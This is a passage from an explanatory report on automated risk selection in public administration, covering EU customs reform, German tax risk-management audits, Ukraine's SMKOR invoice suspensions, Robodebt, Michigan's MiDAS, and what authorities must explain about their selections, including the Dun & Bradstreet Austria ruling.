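The European Parliament and the Council agreed on the reform of the EU customs code on 26 March 2026. The final text, available in EUR-Lex's *Regulation* (2026), is Regulation (EU) 2026/2108 of 16 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU Customs Reform* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 20 September 2026 and will generally apply from 21 September 2027.

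Online shopping is one of the main reasons for the reform. The European Parliament's *Deal reached on Union Customs Code reform* quotes Dirk Gotink, the politician who led the negotiations, as saying that 5.8 billion low-value parcels entered the EU in the previous year, or about 16 million a day. At the 5% rate in the worked example, customs officers would have to check nearly 800,000 parcels every day. In practice, customs will have to use software to select which parcels to leave alone.

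The new EU Customs Authority will send control recommendations to national customs services but will not examine goods itself. It will have around 250 staff, according to the Council of the European Union's *Modernising the EU customs union*, and the national services will continue their own risk analysis. A port will therefore get flags from both the Authority and its national service, and may get more from other member states, with the same number of inspectors.

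The code is meant to take this into account. When the Commission sets common risk criteria, Article 59 requires it to consider the effect on trade and on each country's control resources. The criteria must specify the indicators for selecting goods, the type of check and how long the checks should continue. The time limit is a useful safeguard, since DUO and Senegal's customs service both kept using rules long after circumstances had changed.

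The text is permissive about automation. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, say that AI is expected to have a significant impact on real-time risk analysis. They also provide for AI in the Customs Data Hub to predict risks in consignments before they arrive. Article 58 leaves the control decision to the national customs authorities and does not require an official to look at the case first. Another recital says that a measure still counts as an authority's own when the authority's only part in it is electronic communication through the hub.

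Customs also has to record risk signals, recommendations, decisions and results in the hub, whether they come from risk analysis or random selection. These records could provide the data for a Europe-wide version of the hit-rate comparison in the worked example. That depends largely on whether each record will show how the check was selected, and the Commission still has to specify the details in implementing rules. The Commission must also evaluate risk management at least once a year and publish the non-sensitive parts. If it published hit rates for risk-based and random checks side by side, outsiders could finally judge whether the targeting works.

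Article 63 allows random checks but sets no minimum share for them. A busy port could therefore assign all its inspectors to recommended checks and leave none for random ones. The risk is greatest for companies with "Trust and Check" status, whose shipments customs will check less often. The code lets customs check their goods at any time, but if customs rarely does so, it will have little evidence that the trust is justified.

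The results of a check can also affect goods that nobody has examined. If customs finds non-compliant goods, it must assess whether goods in other consignments present a similar risk, and it may refuse to release those too. The importer can prevent this by proving that the unexamined goods comply. For online sellers, a finding of repeated, systematic violations counts for at least six months as evidence against all the goods they send. One false result at the start could therefore do much more damage than a day's delay.

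### Income tax in Germany

A German income tax return can go from the taxpayer's computer to a binding tax assessment without any official having read it. Since 2016, the law has set conditions for the software that makes this possible. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code allows tax authorities to use risk management systems if they meet at least four requirements:

1. The system selects a sufficient number of cases at random, and officials check them fully.
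2. Officials check the matters that the system has marked as needing a check.
3. Officials can choose cases for a full check themselves.
4. The authorities regularly review whether the system achieves its purpose.

The law therefore requires random selection, which the WTO rule only permits. It also protects an official's power to add a case that the software did not select.

Another sentence in the same subsection forbids the authorities from publishing details of the system if doing so could endanger equal and lawful taxation. Secrecy makes it harder for taxpayers to keep their claims just below a limit, as importers can at customs. But the public cannot examine the German rules as it can Cnaf's odds ratios, so it depends on audit offices to find out how the system performs.

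Section 155(4) lets the software issue an assessment by itself unless there is a reason for an official to deal with the case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by filling in a field on the return meant for information they think an official should read. This takes the case, or the relevant part of it, out of the fully automatic process. Few other systems give people such a simple way to request human review.

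*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* ("Risk management in income tax assessment"), a 2020 report by the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the audit office of the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, describes how income tax returns are processed. Software applies a filter to the data and produces a note for an official if it detects a risk, such as a type of income that the taxpayer has never declared before or a figure very different from last year's. The official is generally supposed to deal only with the points in the notes. If the filter detects nothing, the software can issue the assessment.

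Berlin's finance department gave a similar account when a member of the state parliament asked about the system. Its reply, *Einsatz von KI bei Steuerfestsetzung mittels Risikomanagementsystem (RMS)* ("Use of AI in tax assessment"; Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen, 2024), explained that a fully automatic assessment matches what the taxpayer declared and that only an official can depart from the return. A taxpayer who disagrees with the official can appeal, and a different unit in the tax office then examines the whole case. After that, the taxpayer can go to court.

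This division of labour is cautious, because the software can accept a return on its own but only an official can reject any part of it. If the filter misses an error, the state usually loses money rather than the taxpayer. However, the software may also accept a return in which someone forgot to claim a deduction, and in that case the taxpayer loses money.

Berlin also used this division to explain why nobody had carried out an algorithmic impact assessment or an audit of the system. The department argued that the software does not change anyone's return and so is not an automated decision-making system of the kind that would need one. The system did go through a data protection impact assessment, which Berlin took over from Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia. The department's argument is weak, because DUO's points table did not take away anyone's grant either, and it still exposed some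 groups of students to far more home visits than others. A filter that sends certain taxpayers to an official every year and others never should be assessed for that reason alone.

### What the auditors found in the random cases

Rhineland-Palatinate originally selected 3% of income tax cases at random. Beginning with returns for 2018, it reduced the share to 2%, the same as in the other states. Its offices handle more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so 2% means about 26,000 random checks. At an error rate of 5%, the estimate's margin of error would be less than 0.3 percentage points. That many checks was more than enough to measure what the state's filter missed, whereas the imaginary customs service learned almost nothing from its 50 random checks in a day.

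But the officials did not check the random cases properly. The auditors examined 488 of them in four tax offices and found faults in 293, or 60%. They saw no difference in scope or depth between these checks and the ordinary ones, in which officials only had to deal with the software's notes. Officials tried to establish the facts in only one random case in five. Even when a figure looked doubtful, they often did not check the distance between a taxpayer's home and workplace or the number of days worked.

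The auditors also counted a failure to investigate as a fault, so the 60% is not the share of assessments with the wrong amount of tax. The money involved was modest. On balance, the offices had set the tax more than €175,000 too low, around €360 per random case, and they had not sufficiently checked almost €2.1 million in declared amounts. Some taxpayers had paid too much, but less than €9,000 in total.

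The effect on the evaluation of the system is more serious. National working groups decide which rules to add or change, and most of the data Rhineland-Palatinate gives them comes from random cases. If 5% of returns contained an error but officials noticed only two in five of those errors, the 26,000 checks would produce a very precise error rate of 2%, less than half the true rate, and the filter would look much better than it was.

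In nearly 40% of the cases the auditors examined, staff had not correctly recorded the information from the taxpayer. They often entered figures in the wrong field, sometimes a different one each year, which made it impossible to compare a return with the previous year's. Officials also changed figures without marking the change. Analysts could then no longer tell what the taxpayer had declared and what the official had corrected, which they need to know to judge the filter.

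The audit does not establish why officials treated the random cases so lightly, but their ordinary work may explain much of it. In most cases, the tax administration tells them to deal only with the notes, but in one case out of 50 it expects them to question everything. Taxpayers also keep most of their receipts at home, so a full check means writing to people whom officials have no reason to suspect. Officials who also have many flagged returns to process have reason to put that off.

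The auditors wanted clearer instructions telling officials to ask for the necessary documents, apply no minimum amount, record their reasons and stop accepting claims merely because they seem "credible and plausible". They also wanted heads of section to approve the random cases. The state tax administration promised to review the instructions but said such approval did not fit the procedure that the federal government and the states were developing. It replied that officials had handled most of the cases before attending new training courses and were now making more corrections. A rise in corrections is encouraging but does not show how many errors officials still miss, which a second audit of a few hundred random cases would reveal.

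A smaller quota might help more than another course. If the offices checked only 1% of cases at random, they would still do 13,000 random checks a year, and the margin of error at a 5% error rate would be less than 0.4 percentage points. Officials would have twice as long for each case, and 13,000 thorough checks would measure the error rate far better than 26,000 superficial ones.

Audit offices in Bavaria and Berlin had reported problems similar to those in Rhineland-Palatinate. Bavaria's audit office, the ORH, reviewed the risk management system again in 2022 and found that it still had defects more than ten years after its introduction. It also criticised the model that sorts cases into risk classes, and recommended that the state stop using the model until someone had established whether it was worth the money.

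ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025) ("Risk management in income tax") reports that Bavaria's finance ministry then refused to set up special teams to check the quality of the random cases, because there was no evidence from other states that such teams helped. The ORH pointed out that only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams, so nobody could have expected evidence from several states. In November 2024, the ministry reported that it had discussed the random cases at training courses and at a meeting of senior staff. A comparison of two of the risk classes had been approved that March and was awaiting a decision on whether it was technically feasible.

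In June 2025, the ORH stated that the ministry had largely addressed its concerns. That seems generous, because the courses and the meeting the ministry listed don't prove that officials now check random cases more thoroughly, and the comparison of risk classes had not yet produced any results.

### Does the German system still use only fixed rules?

Berlin's finance department stated that in August 2024 the system in Berlin and all the other German states was "fully rule-based". Nobody had trained it on data. Germany therefore combined fixed rules, a random draw and cases that officials chose themselves, without a statistical risk score like the one Cnaf uses.

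The department nevertheless called the system AI, arguing that rule-based systems are a branch of the field. A report that German tax offices "use AI" to select returns may therefore refer only to a list of conditions.

Since then, several states have introduced tools that do use newer methods, but for other purposes. Haufe's *Finanzerwaltung NRW bringt eigene KI-Lösung in die Praxis* (2026) describes a chatbot that three tax offices in North Rhine-Westphalia have been testing since June 2026. It summarises documents and drafts texts for staff. In Hesse, according to WNOZ's *Kollege KI*, a program called Kibus searches large amounts of data for signs of tax evasion, even when investigators do not know in advance what they are looking for. Investigators use it for material such as leaked documents, which is a different task from filtering ordinary income tax returns.

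Neither tool shows that the filter itself has changed since the statement of August 2024, but that description may be out of date, because the department's reply already mentioned that Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia would program any more advanced AI components for the shared system. If the states add a trained model, the random cases would be the obvious training data. If those cases were like the ones in Rhineland-Palatinate, every return with an error that an official had overlooked would count as a correct one in training.

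## Measures taken without an official

German tax software can accept an income tax return by itself, but only an official can reject any part of one. Other authorities let software act against people. An automatic measure is a step that the system takes without an official and that affects a person, such as blocking an invoice or issuing a debt notice. Ukraine's tax service takes such measures against thousands of companies every month.

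### How Ukraine blocks an invoice

When a Ukrainian company sells goods, it adds value-added tax (VAT) to the price and records the sale on a tax invoice. The buyer can deduct that VAT from its own tax bill, which is called a tax credit, but only once the seller has entered the invoice in a central electronic register. Fraudsters exploit this by issuing invoices for goods that never existed. If the seller then disappears without paying the VAT, the state loses money when the buyer claims the credit.

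Since 2017, software known as SMKOR has checked invoices before registering them. The current rules are in the government's Procedure No. 1165, last amended in August 2025. Slightly simplified, they work like this:

```
an invoice arrives:
    if it passes a test for unconditional registration:   register
    else if the seller is on the risk list:               suspend
    else if the sale meets a risk criterion
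         and the seller has no positive tax history:      suspend
    else:                                                 register
```

Sellers who have declared and paid more than 10 million hryvnias of VAT (roughly €200,000) over the past year pass the first test, as do most invoices for 10,000 hryvnias or less. A company can show a positive tax history, for example, by having at least five employees and paying them more than twice the minimum wage on average. Such tests favour large, established companies over new ones.

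A regional commission of tax officials decides which companies go on the risk list. Once a company is listed, the software suspends the invoice for each later sale, whatever it is for, unless one of the tests for unconditional registration applies.

The criteria for individual sales need no official at all. The most important one compares how much of a product the company has sold with how much it has bought:

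```
balance = 1.5 * purchases since 2017 - sales since 2017
suspend if the new sale > balance
```

The software multiplies a company's purchases by 1.5, to allow for a normal mark-up, and subtracts its sales. A wholesaler who has bought tiles for 1,000,000 hryvnias and sold tiles for 1,300,000 therefore has a balance of 200,000. The software lets her next invoice through if it is for 150,000 and suspends it if it is for 250,000, because a company that sells far more than it has bought may be inventing the goods.

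But a baker who buys flour and sells bread has bought no bread, so every sale exceeds his balance. He can submit a data table that lists what he buys and sells. Once a commission or the software accepts the table, the criterion no longer applies to the products on it.

Ukraine's state audit office, the Accounting Chamber (2024), reported in a study of appeals against tax decisions that the software suspended 7.7 million invoices and corrections to invoices between 2021 and mid-2024, 4.5 million of them because of this criterion. It suspended another 1.8 million because a commission had put the seller on the risk list on the basis of "available tax information", which can cover almost anything in the tax service's files.

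### A rule change in October 2022

Until October 2022, the sales criterion applied only if products from an official list of risky goods made up most of the company's unsold stock, as calculated from the register. The government then removed this condition. The finance ministry had predicted that the changes would affect up to 11,215 companies a year. In the last three months of 2022 alone, 65,188 companies had an invoice suspended, over 40% of those that submitted any.

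These figures come from *SMKOR as VAT administration system*, a 2023 investigation by the Business Ombudsman Council, which handles companies' complaints about the state. The Council recommended testing new criteria on old invoices before introducing them. The ministry could easily have done so, because the register already contained more than five years of invoices.

In 2023, the SMKOR software suspended 0.9% of invoices, but 46% of the companies that submitted any had at least one suspended. The average company submitted about 1,400 invoices that year, so even a low suspension rate can affect a large share of companies. The state correctly pointed out that SMKOR suspended only about 1% of invoices, but that figure does not show how many companies were affected.

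### From suspension to court

On the day of the suspension, the software sends the seller a receipt that names the criterion and the calculated value. The seller has 365 days from the date of the sale to send an explanation and supporting documents. A regional commission then registers the invoice or refuses to. After a refusal, the seller can complain to a central commission within ten working days or go to court.

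The finance ministry estimated that preparing the documents for one invoice takes an hour and costs 39.26 hryvnias, less than a euro. More than half of the companies in the Business Ombudsman Council's survey said it took over 12 hours.

The central commission is supposed to decide within ten working days. In 2022 it took 306 days, because laws passed during the pandemic and the war had suspended the deadline. According to the Accounting Chamber, the commission has met its deadlines since August 2023. The auditors also examined 1,999 court judgments from 2021 to 2023 that ordered the tax service to register an invoice. The tax service took between six months and two years to carry out half of them. In the first half of 2024, it carried out 69% of such judgments within three months.

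A suspension also harms the buyer. A buyer that has paid 120,000 hryvnias for goods, including 20,000 of VAT, cannot deduct the 20,000 until the tax service registers the invoice. The Business Ombudsman Council found that the buyer had no right to appeal, although it was the one losing the tax credit. Some buyers therefore withheld part of the payment until registration, which passed the cost back to the seller. In an Accounting Chamber survey of 24 companies, two thirds said buyers had stopped working with them. The sample is too small to show how common this harm is.

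The risk list does more damage than a single suspension. Fewer than 10% of listed companies still submit invoices, according to the Business Ombudsman Council. More than half of the listed companies it surveyed said the disputed purchases made up less than a tenth of their tax credit for the year. The Council proposed letting a company set aside the disputed amount and keep trading while the tax service investigates. This would protect the state's money with much less harm to the company.

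### Fewer blocked invoices

The State Tax Service of Ukraine says it reduced the share of blocked invoices from 0.76% at the beginning of 2025 to 0.14% in 2026. The starting figure is uncertain because, according to 112.ua's *The number of blocked tax invoices has decreased by half*, an earlier head of the service gave 0.76% as the share for all of 2024 and 0.35% for 2025 up to the time of the statement.

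Looser criteria may explain part of the later fall. In September 2025, the government raised several limits and doubled the size of invoice that can pass without further checks from 5,000 to 10,000 hryvnias (State Tax Service of Ukraine, 2025). This cannot explain the earlier fall to 0.35%. Complaints had also begun to decline before the change. The Business Ombudsman Council's *2024 annual report* (2025) lists VAT invoice suspensions among the problems that companies complained about less often.

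The decline is good news for companies, but it does not show that the software has become better at finding fraud. A service that suspended 0.14% of invoices at random would report the same percentage. According to The Public's *The number of blocked tax invoices has decreased almost fourfold*, the acting head of the service says that most of the companies still affected have chosen the shadow economy. Figures from April 2026 make that hard to accept without further evidence. *Tax invoices under suspension* (Melnychenko, 2026) reports that sellers submitted documents for 45,000 blocked invoices that month, and that commissions and courts unblocked nearly 45,700. Some of the unblocked invoices came from earlier months, but the tax service evidently registers most invoices eventually if sellers submit documents for them. Nearly 9,000 companies had an invoice blocked that month, 6% of those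 that submitted invoices.

The auditors' figures show a similar pattern for earlier years. From 2021 to mid-2024, the software suspended invoices with 144 billion hryvnias of VAT. Sellers sent no documents for invoices with 43 billion of that VAT, and regional commissions refused to register invoices with another 18.6 billion. The remaining VAT, about 82 billion or 57%, was on invoices that the tax service later registered or had not yet decided on.

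### How often companies win

Published success rates range from 27% to 95%, mainly because they count different disputes.

| Dispute | Period | Decided for the company | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268,400 complaints to the central commission about refusals to register an invoice | 2021 to mid-2024 | 49.4% | Accounting Chamber |
| 353 complaints to the central commission about being on the risk list | July 2023 to mid-2024 | 33.7% | Accounting Chamber |
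| 19 administrative appeals about being on the risk list | April 2026 | 8 of 19 | Melnychenko |
| 4,176 first-instance court cases about suspended invoices | 2021 | 93.5% | Business Ombudsman Council |
| 3,607 first-instance court cases about suspended invoices | 2022 | 94.4% | Business Ombudsman Council |
| More than 44,000 administrative appeals against tax decisions generally | 2021 to mid-2024 | 27% | Accounting Chamber |
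| Almost 73,000 court cases about tax decisions generally | 2021 to mid-2024 | 75% | Accounting Chamber |

The 27% clearly leaves out complaints about refused invoices, since there were six times as many of those. A lawyer in UNN's *Blocking of tax invoices* also claims a success rate of almost 95%, but only for the lawyer's own court cases.

The high success rates in court do not prove that automatic suspension is inaccurate, although the Business Ombudsman Council treats them as proof. The courts decided 3,607 cases in 2022, while the software suspended 2.2 million invoices. Companies with weak evidence rarely pay a lawyer, and companies that invent their sales have good reason to avoid court. The courts also review refusals by commissions, so the 94% success rate reflects the officials' decisions more than the software's.

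The tax service says companies win in court because they present evidence they never gave the commissions. The Accounting Chamber read some of the judgments and found that courts had also ruled against the tax service because it had not proved its "available tax information" or had ignored documents that were sufficient for registration.

The complaints to the central commission are better evidence of a problem, because the tax service granted half of them even though it was judging its own colleagues. Regional commissions issued 426,000 refusals in the period, and the central commission overturned 132,600. That is about three in ten of all refusals, counting those nobody challenged. The Accounting Chamber's *The State Tax Service has improved strategic planning and approaches to assessing* (2025) reports that the tax service had carried out seven of the auditors' ten recommendations by August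 2025, including an update to the list of codes that commissions use to classify "tax information".

### Robodebt

SMKOR holds up a transaction still under way, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for overpaid benefits from earlier years. The income data it used were mostly correct, but many of the debts it claimed did not exist.

The tax office knew how much each person had earned in a year, but benefits depended on their earnings in each fortnight. The welfare department's software compared the annual figure with the fortnightly amounts that people had reported, and sent them a request to explain any difference. If they did not answer or could no longer find their payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the period of employment in the tax data, often the whole year, and calculated a debt.

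Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half. Under simplified rates, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$200. He correctly reports no income while unemployed.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
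| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not applicable | A$200 |

The software would calculate that he had received A$400 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owed A$5,200, although he owes nothing. Averaging works for someone with a steady wage, but people who claim benefits for part of a year have earnings that vary.

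Before Robodebt, staff usually asked employers for payroll records when the figures did not match. The scheme left that work to recipients, which let the department increase its reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Later versions gave staff a larger role but kept the income averaging.

In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. When the same court approved a class action settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed debts of about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

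A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging did not comply with the law. Tribunal members later reached the same conclusion in individual appeals. The department did not challenge those decisions in court, where a ruling would have been public and binding, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the department pursued them for debts.

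The government accepted the commission's 56 recommendations, some only in principle. It has since revived an expert council that oversees administrative decision-making, and in 2024 it began consulting on a legal framework for automated decisions. In September 2025, it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. A change from December 2020 may do more to prevent the same mistake. Recipients now report what they were paid in each fortnight, and employers' payroll data fill in much of the form. The department therefore has pay data for each fortnight, the period the benefit rules refer to, and has no reason to average them.

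### MiDAS

The US state of Michigan went further and let software decide that people had committed fraud. Its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013 to look for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. The software also spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter, which led to the same mistake as Robodebt.

When MiDAS found a difference, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire, usually with ten days to reply. Many people had stopped claiming by then and no longer looked at their accounts. If a claimant did not reply, or chose certain answers, the software recorded fraud. It then issued a demand for repayment and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Until the agency stopped the practice in 2015, all this could happen before any staff member read the case.

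The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone and found 85% of them wrong. (An earlier review of 22,427 such cases had found 93% wrong.) It also reviewed 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the staff helped. Even 44% is far too high an error rate for accusations of fraud. Some of the people the agency cleared may still have received too much money by mistake, but failing to answer a questionnaire is not evidence of intent to defraud.

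In 2022, Michigan's supreme court ruled that claimants could sue the state for violating their constitutional right to a fair procedure. The state then agreed to a US$20 million settlement.

### The case for letting software act

Ukrainian companies submitted 274 million invoices in 2023, or about 750,000 a day. Spending one minute on each would take more than 1,500 officials working eight hours a day, every day of the year, and a minute is not enough to find out whether a delivery took place. Without software, the tax service would have to register nearly all invoices unchecked or delay nearly all of them.

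Suspension also stops fraud before the money is gone. Nearly one in three companies with a suspended invoice sent no documents to defend it. The Accounting Chamber's possible explanations include fictitious sales, bookkeeping mistakes and a lack of staff to prepare the papers. Nobody knows how much fraud SMKOR prevents. The tax service could estimate it by investigating random samples of suspended invoices, including undefended ones, and of registered invoices.

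Automation can also make treatment more equal. The Business Ombudsman Council is one of SMKOR's harshest critics, yet it wants more automation. It often saw regional commissions reach opposite decisions about similar companies, and it regards automatic checks as the best protection against corruption. It objected to the October 2022 change partly because companies now needed a commission to accept their data tables before they could trade normally.

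Most automatic steps cause no dispute because they give people what they asked for. The State Tax Service of Ukraine says that software now registers 99.9% of invoices. Germany's automatic tax assessments are another example. The loss from a wrongly accepted return or invoice is usually spread across all taxpayers, but a wrongly suspended invoice or an invented debt harms one company or person, who may then be unable to pay the rent.

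### Why some automatic measures fail

An automatic measure is much safer when the data record the same fact that the legal rule depends on, such as whether a tax return arrived by the deadline. Accurate data about a different fact are not enough. Robodebt used correct annual income figures where fortnightly figures were needed. SMKOR may contain exact records of how much flour a baker has bought, but these do not establish whether he delivered any bread.

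In these failures, people also had to disprove the software's conclusion. Australians had to find payslips that could be several years old, and a Michigan claimant who missed a message could be classed as a fraudster by default. In Ukraine, the courts have put part of the burden back on the state. A company that sold sunflower seeds had sent the tax service contracts, delivery notes, bank statements and an inspection report on its warehouses, but the service replied that documents were missing. The Supreme Court held that the service must give specific reasons for a refusal, according to Sud.ua's *The State Tax Service cannot refuse business without specific reasons*.

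Under one Ukrainian rule, a company comes off the risk list if it sends documents to show that it does not belong there and the regional commission does not decide within seven working days. The company therefore benefits when the state fails to respond, whereas under Robodebt and MiDAS a failure to respond counted against the person being checked.

An authority can often reverse a measure, but this may not undo the harm. The tax service can register an invoice eight months late, but the buyer may have found another supplier by then. Australia repaid the money it had collected, but that did not make up for years of letters from debt collectors. A correction helps less the longer the appeal takes, so a company that will run out of cash in three months gains little from a 94% chance of winning in court.

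Ukraine could extend the seven-day rule to suspended invoices. The software would still stop a suspicious invoice at once, but the suspension would end after seven days unless an official gave a specific reason to continue it. Some fake invoices would get through whenever the commissions were short of staff. To limit that risk, the tax service could allow longer suspensions for large amounts or for sellers with no assets to pay the tax later.

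## Why a selection is hard to explain and to challenge

When Ukraine's software suspends an invoice, the seller learns which criterion the invoice met and can complain if a commission then refuses to register it. But someone whose file is selected for inspection usually gets no reason and has nothing to appeal, because the authority has not yet made a legal decision about them.

### What a useful explanation contains

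A useful explanation lets the person selected correct a wrong figure or argue that a criterion should not count. How much an authority can explain depends on how it selected the case.

A fixed rule should be the easiest to explain, since anyone who knows the rule can check whether it applied. Authorities often keep their rules secret, however, because people who know a limit can stay just below it. German law even forbids publication where it could endanger equal taxation. But an authority can usually name the fact that triggered a rule without revealing the limit. If customs compares the weight an importer declares with the weight the carrier reports, it could write:

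> We are checking declaration 4417 because you declared 18,400 kg of tiles and the carrier reported 22,100 kg. A fixed rule selects every declaration with a large difference between these two weights. If the carrier's figure is wrong, please send us the packing list or a weighing certificate.

A smuggler learns from this only that the weights should match, which he probably knew already. A selection based on a watchlist is harder to explain, because the entry may come from a tip by an employee whom the importer could identify. The authority can then say that it acted on information from a third party and show the details to a court.

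Risk scores can also be hard to explain because the parts of many models have no simple meaning. Cnaf's logistic regression has one weight for each characteristic, but another common type of model adds up the results of several hundred small decision trees, each of which uses a few yes-or-no questions to move the score slightly up or down. A taxpayer who received a printout of all the trees would still not understand their score.

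Analysts can instead divide the finished score among the characteristics. A popular method uses Shapley values, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Suppose a model gives companies these scores:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Established, small refund claim | 10 |
| New, small refund claim | 20 |
| Established, large refund claim | 10 |
| New, large refund claim | 60 |

A new company with a large claim scores 50 points more than an established one with a small claim. To divide those 50 points, the method adds the two characteristics in both orders and averages the points each one contributes. Being new adds 10 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is 30. The large claim adds nothing if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is 20.

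The shares add up correctly, but they don't reliably show what would have happened with different data. An established company with the same large claim would have scored 50 points less, not 30. Someone who wants to know whether a wrong registration date led to the check needs the 50-point figure.

The single mother from the Cnaf example, if she also has a 20-year-old living at home, could get such an explanation. Assume again that the reference household has a 5% probability of a large, long overpayment. Under model 2, her own probability is then about 34%. The notice might read:

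> An inspector will check your file because its risk score was among the highest in your area this month. The score does not mean that you made a mistake. About two thirds of households with a score like yours have no large overpayment. Three facts raised your score: you receive €700 a month in benefits, €260 of this is *prime d'activité*, and you have a child over 19 at home. If you received €240 of *prime d'activité*, we would estimate a 28% chance of a large overpayment instead of 34%. Please tell the inspector if any of these facts are wrong.

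Even with this notice, she cannot tell whether an estimate of 28% would have been low enough to avoid the visit. That depends on how other households scored and how many inspectors were working, so the authority would also have to record the lowest score among the households it checked that month.

A random draw offers no reason that concerns the person at all. The authority can only explain the procedure and show that it followed it:

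> We selected your tax return in a random draw. We check 2 in every 100 returns this way to find out how many contain errors. Nothing in your return affected the draw, and we do not suspect a mistake. Your number was 30,518. You can confirm the result with the code we published before the draw and the seed we published afterwards.

The last two sentences matter because an official who wants to harass a company could call the check random. Telling a company that it was chosen by lot is also incomplete if some companies are more likely to be drawn than others. In the Fujian district described earlier, a company in class D is over four times as likely to be drawn as one in class B, so the company's class explains most of the difference in how often inspectors turn up. A company that is told about the draw but not about its class doesn't learn about the part of the decision it might want to dispute.

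An authority cannot truthfully write any of these notices if it combines several methods and does not record which one led to the selection. An official who is asked months later why a case was selected will look through the file, find something that could have justified a check, and may sincerely but wrongly give that as the reason. Ten years later, it was easy to reconstruct DUO's points table, but hard to reconstruct why officials had picked particular students from the list.

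Cnaf's inspectors may also be unable to tell a family they visit why it ranked near the top of their list. The list is in order of score, but the agency told the court that inspectors do not have direct access to the scores, according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, the lawyer for the organisations suing Cnaf.

When a system combines several selection methods, a useful explanation lists every method that would have selected the case and anything an official added or removed. If the check must be a surprise, the authority can hand over the explanation at the door or send it afterwards.

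### Does secrecy stop people from cheating?

Cnaf used to argue that publishing its code would help fraudsters. It refused to hand the code over, according to Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*, an interview with Bastien Le Querrec of the digital rights group that leads the lawsuit. In December 2022, the French commission on access to administrative documents said that Cnaf could withhold the version in use but had to release older ones. In 2023, Cnaf released two old versions but blacked out some criteria that it still used.

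Cnaf published the code and coefficients of its new model on 15 January 2026. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh notes that five days later, Cnaf's lawyers filed a brief that still defended keeping the code secret and did not mention the publication.

A cheat who knew the coefficients could lower their household's score by declaring a high income, but this would also lower its benefits. Hiding a 20-year-old child would require a false declaration, which is itself a risk. Manipulating most of the model's characteristics would have similar drawbacks, because Cnaf chose them for their connection with the benefit rules.

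The corrections to pre-filled income are an exception. Anyone can now read that repeated corrections count only above an average of €150 a month, so a cheat could keep the average at €140. The specialist unit may still catch the cheat, but secrecy would have protected this limit better.

DUO's experience also suggests that publishing the criteria does little harm when people cannot easily change the facts those criteria use. Its three criteria had been public since 2012, yet its hit rate was only slightly lower in 2019 than in 2014. The evidence is weak, because few students read letters to parliament and the mix of students changed between those years. Still, a student who knows that living near her parents raises her score has little control over where they live.

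The case for secrecy is therefore strong for limits that people can easily stay under, such as a customs value, but weak for most facts about a family. An authority could withhold those limits and publish the rest. Cnaf can also use random checks to test whether its own openness has helped cheats adapt. If it has, the checks should find more overpayments among households with low scores than they did before January 2026.

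Cnaf has published the model, but Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports La Quadrature du Net's complaint that Cnaf has not released the training data. Without that data, outsiders cannot test whether the model reproduces social bias. Cnaf could hardly publish 12,000 families' files, but it could let independent researchers analyse them under supervision.

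The explanatory note is also less precise than the code. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh found that the note leaves out the code's restriction of two criteria to children over 16. It also does not specify whether "income" means each adult's income or the whole household's. A couple using the note to work out their score could easily choose the wrong factor.

### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), on 27 February 2025, on what people can demand to know about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result. An Austrian court ordered the agency to tell her, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the order, decided the agency had already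 told her enough.

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to obtain the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result.

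This supports notices like the one to the single mother. By the same standard, Cnaf's table of odds ratios would be a good source for an explanation but not an explanation. An authority that does not log its selections also has trouble with the words "actually applied", because it can describe its methods in general but does not know which of them it applied to the person asking.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. Austrian law generally excluded access where it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access and decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible compromise, since the company does not make the decision itself and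 its competitors do not see what it submits.

Two limits weaken the judgment's effect on governments. The duty applies only to decisions that a machine makes alone, and most authorities insist that an official decides whom to check. Article 23 of the GDPR also allows national laws to restrict access for purposes such as taxation and social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A tax office that bought its software from a private company can no longer simply cite the supplier's trade secrets, but it may still be able to cite a law against revealing how it detects fraud.

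### A step that nobody can appeal

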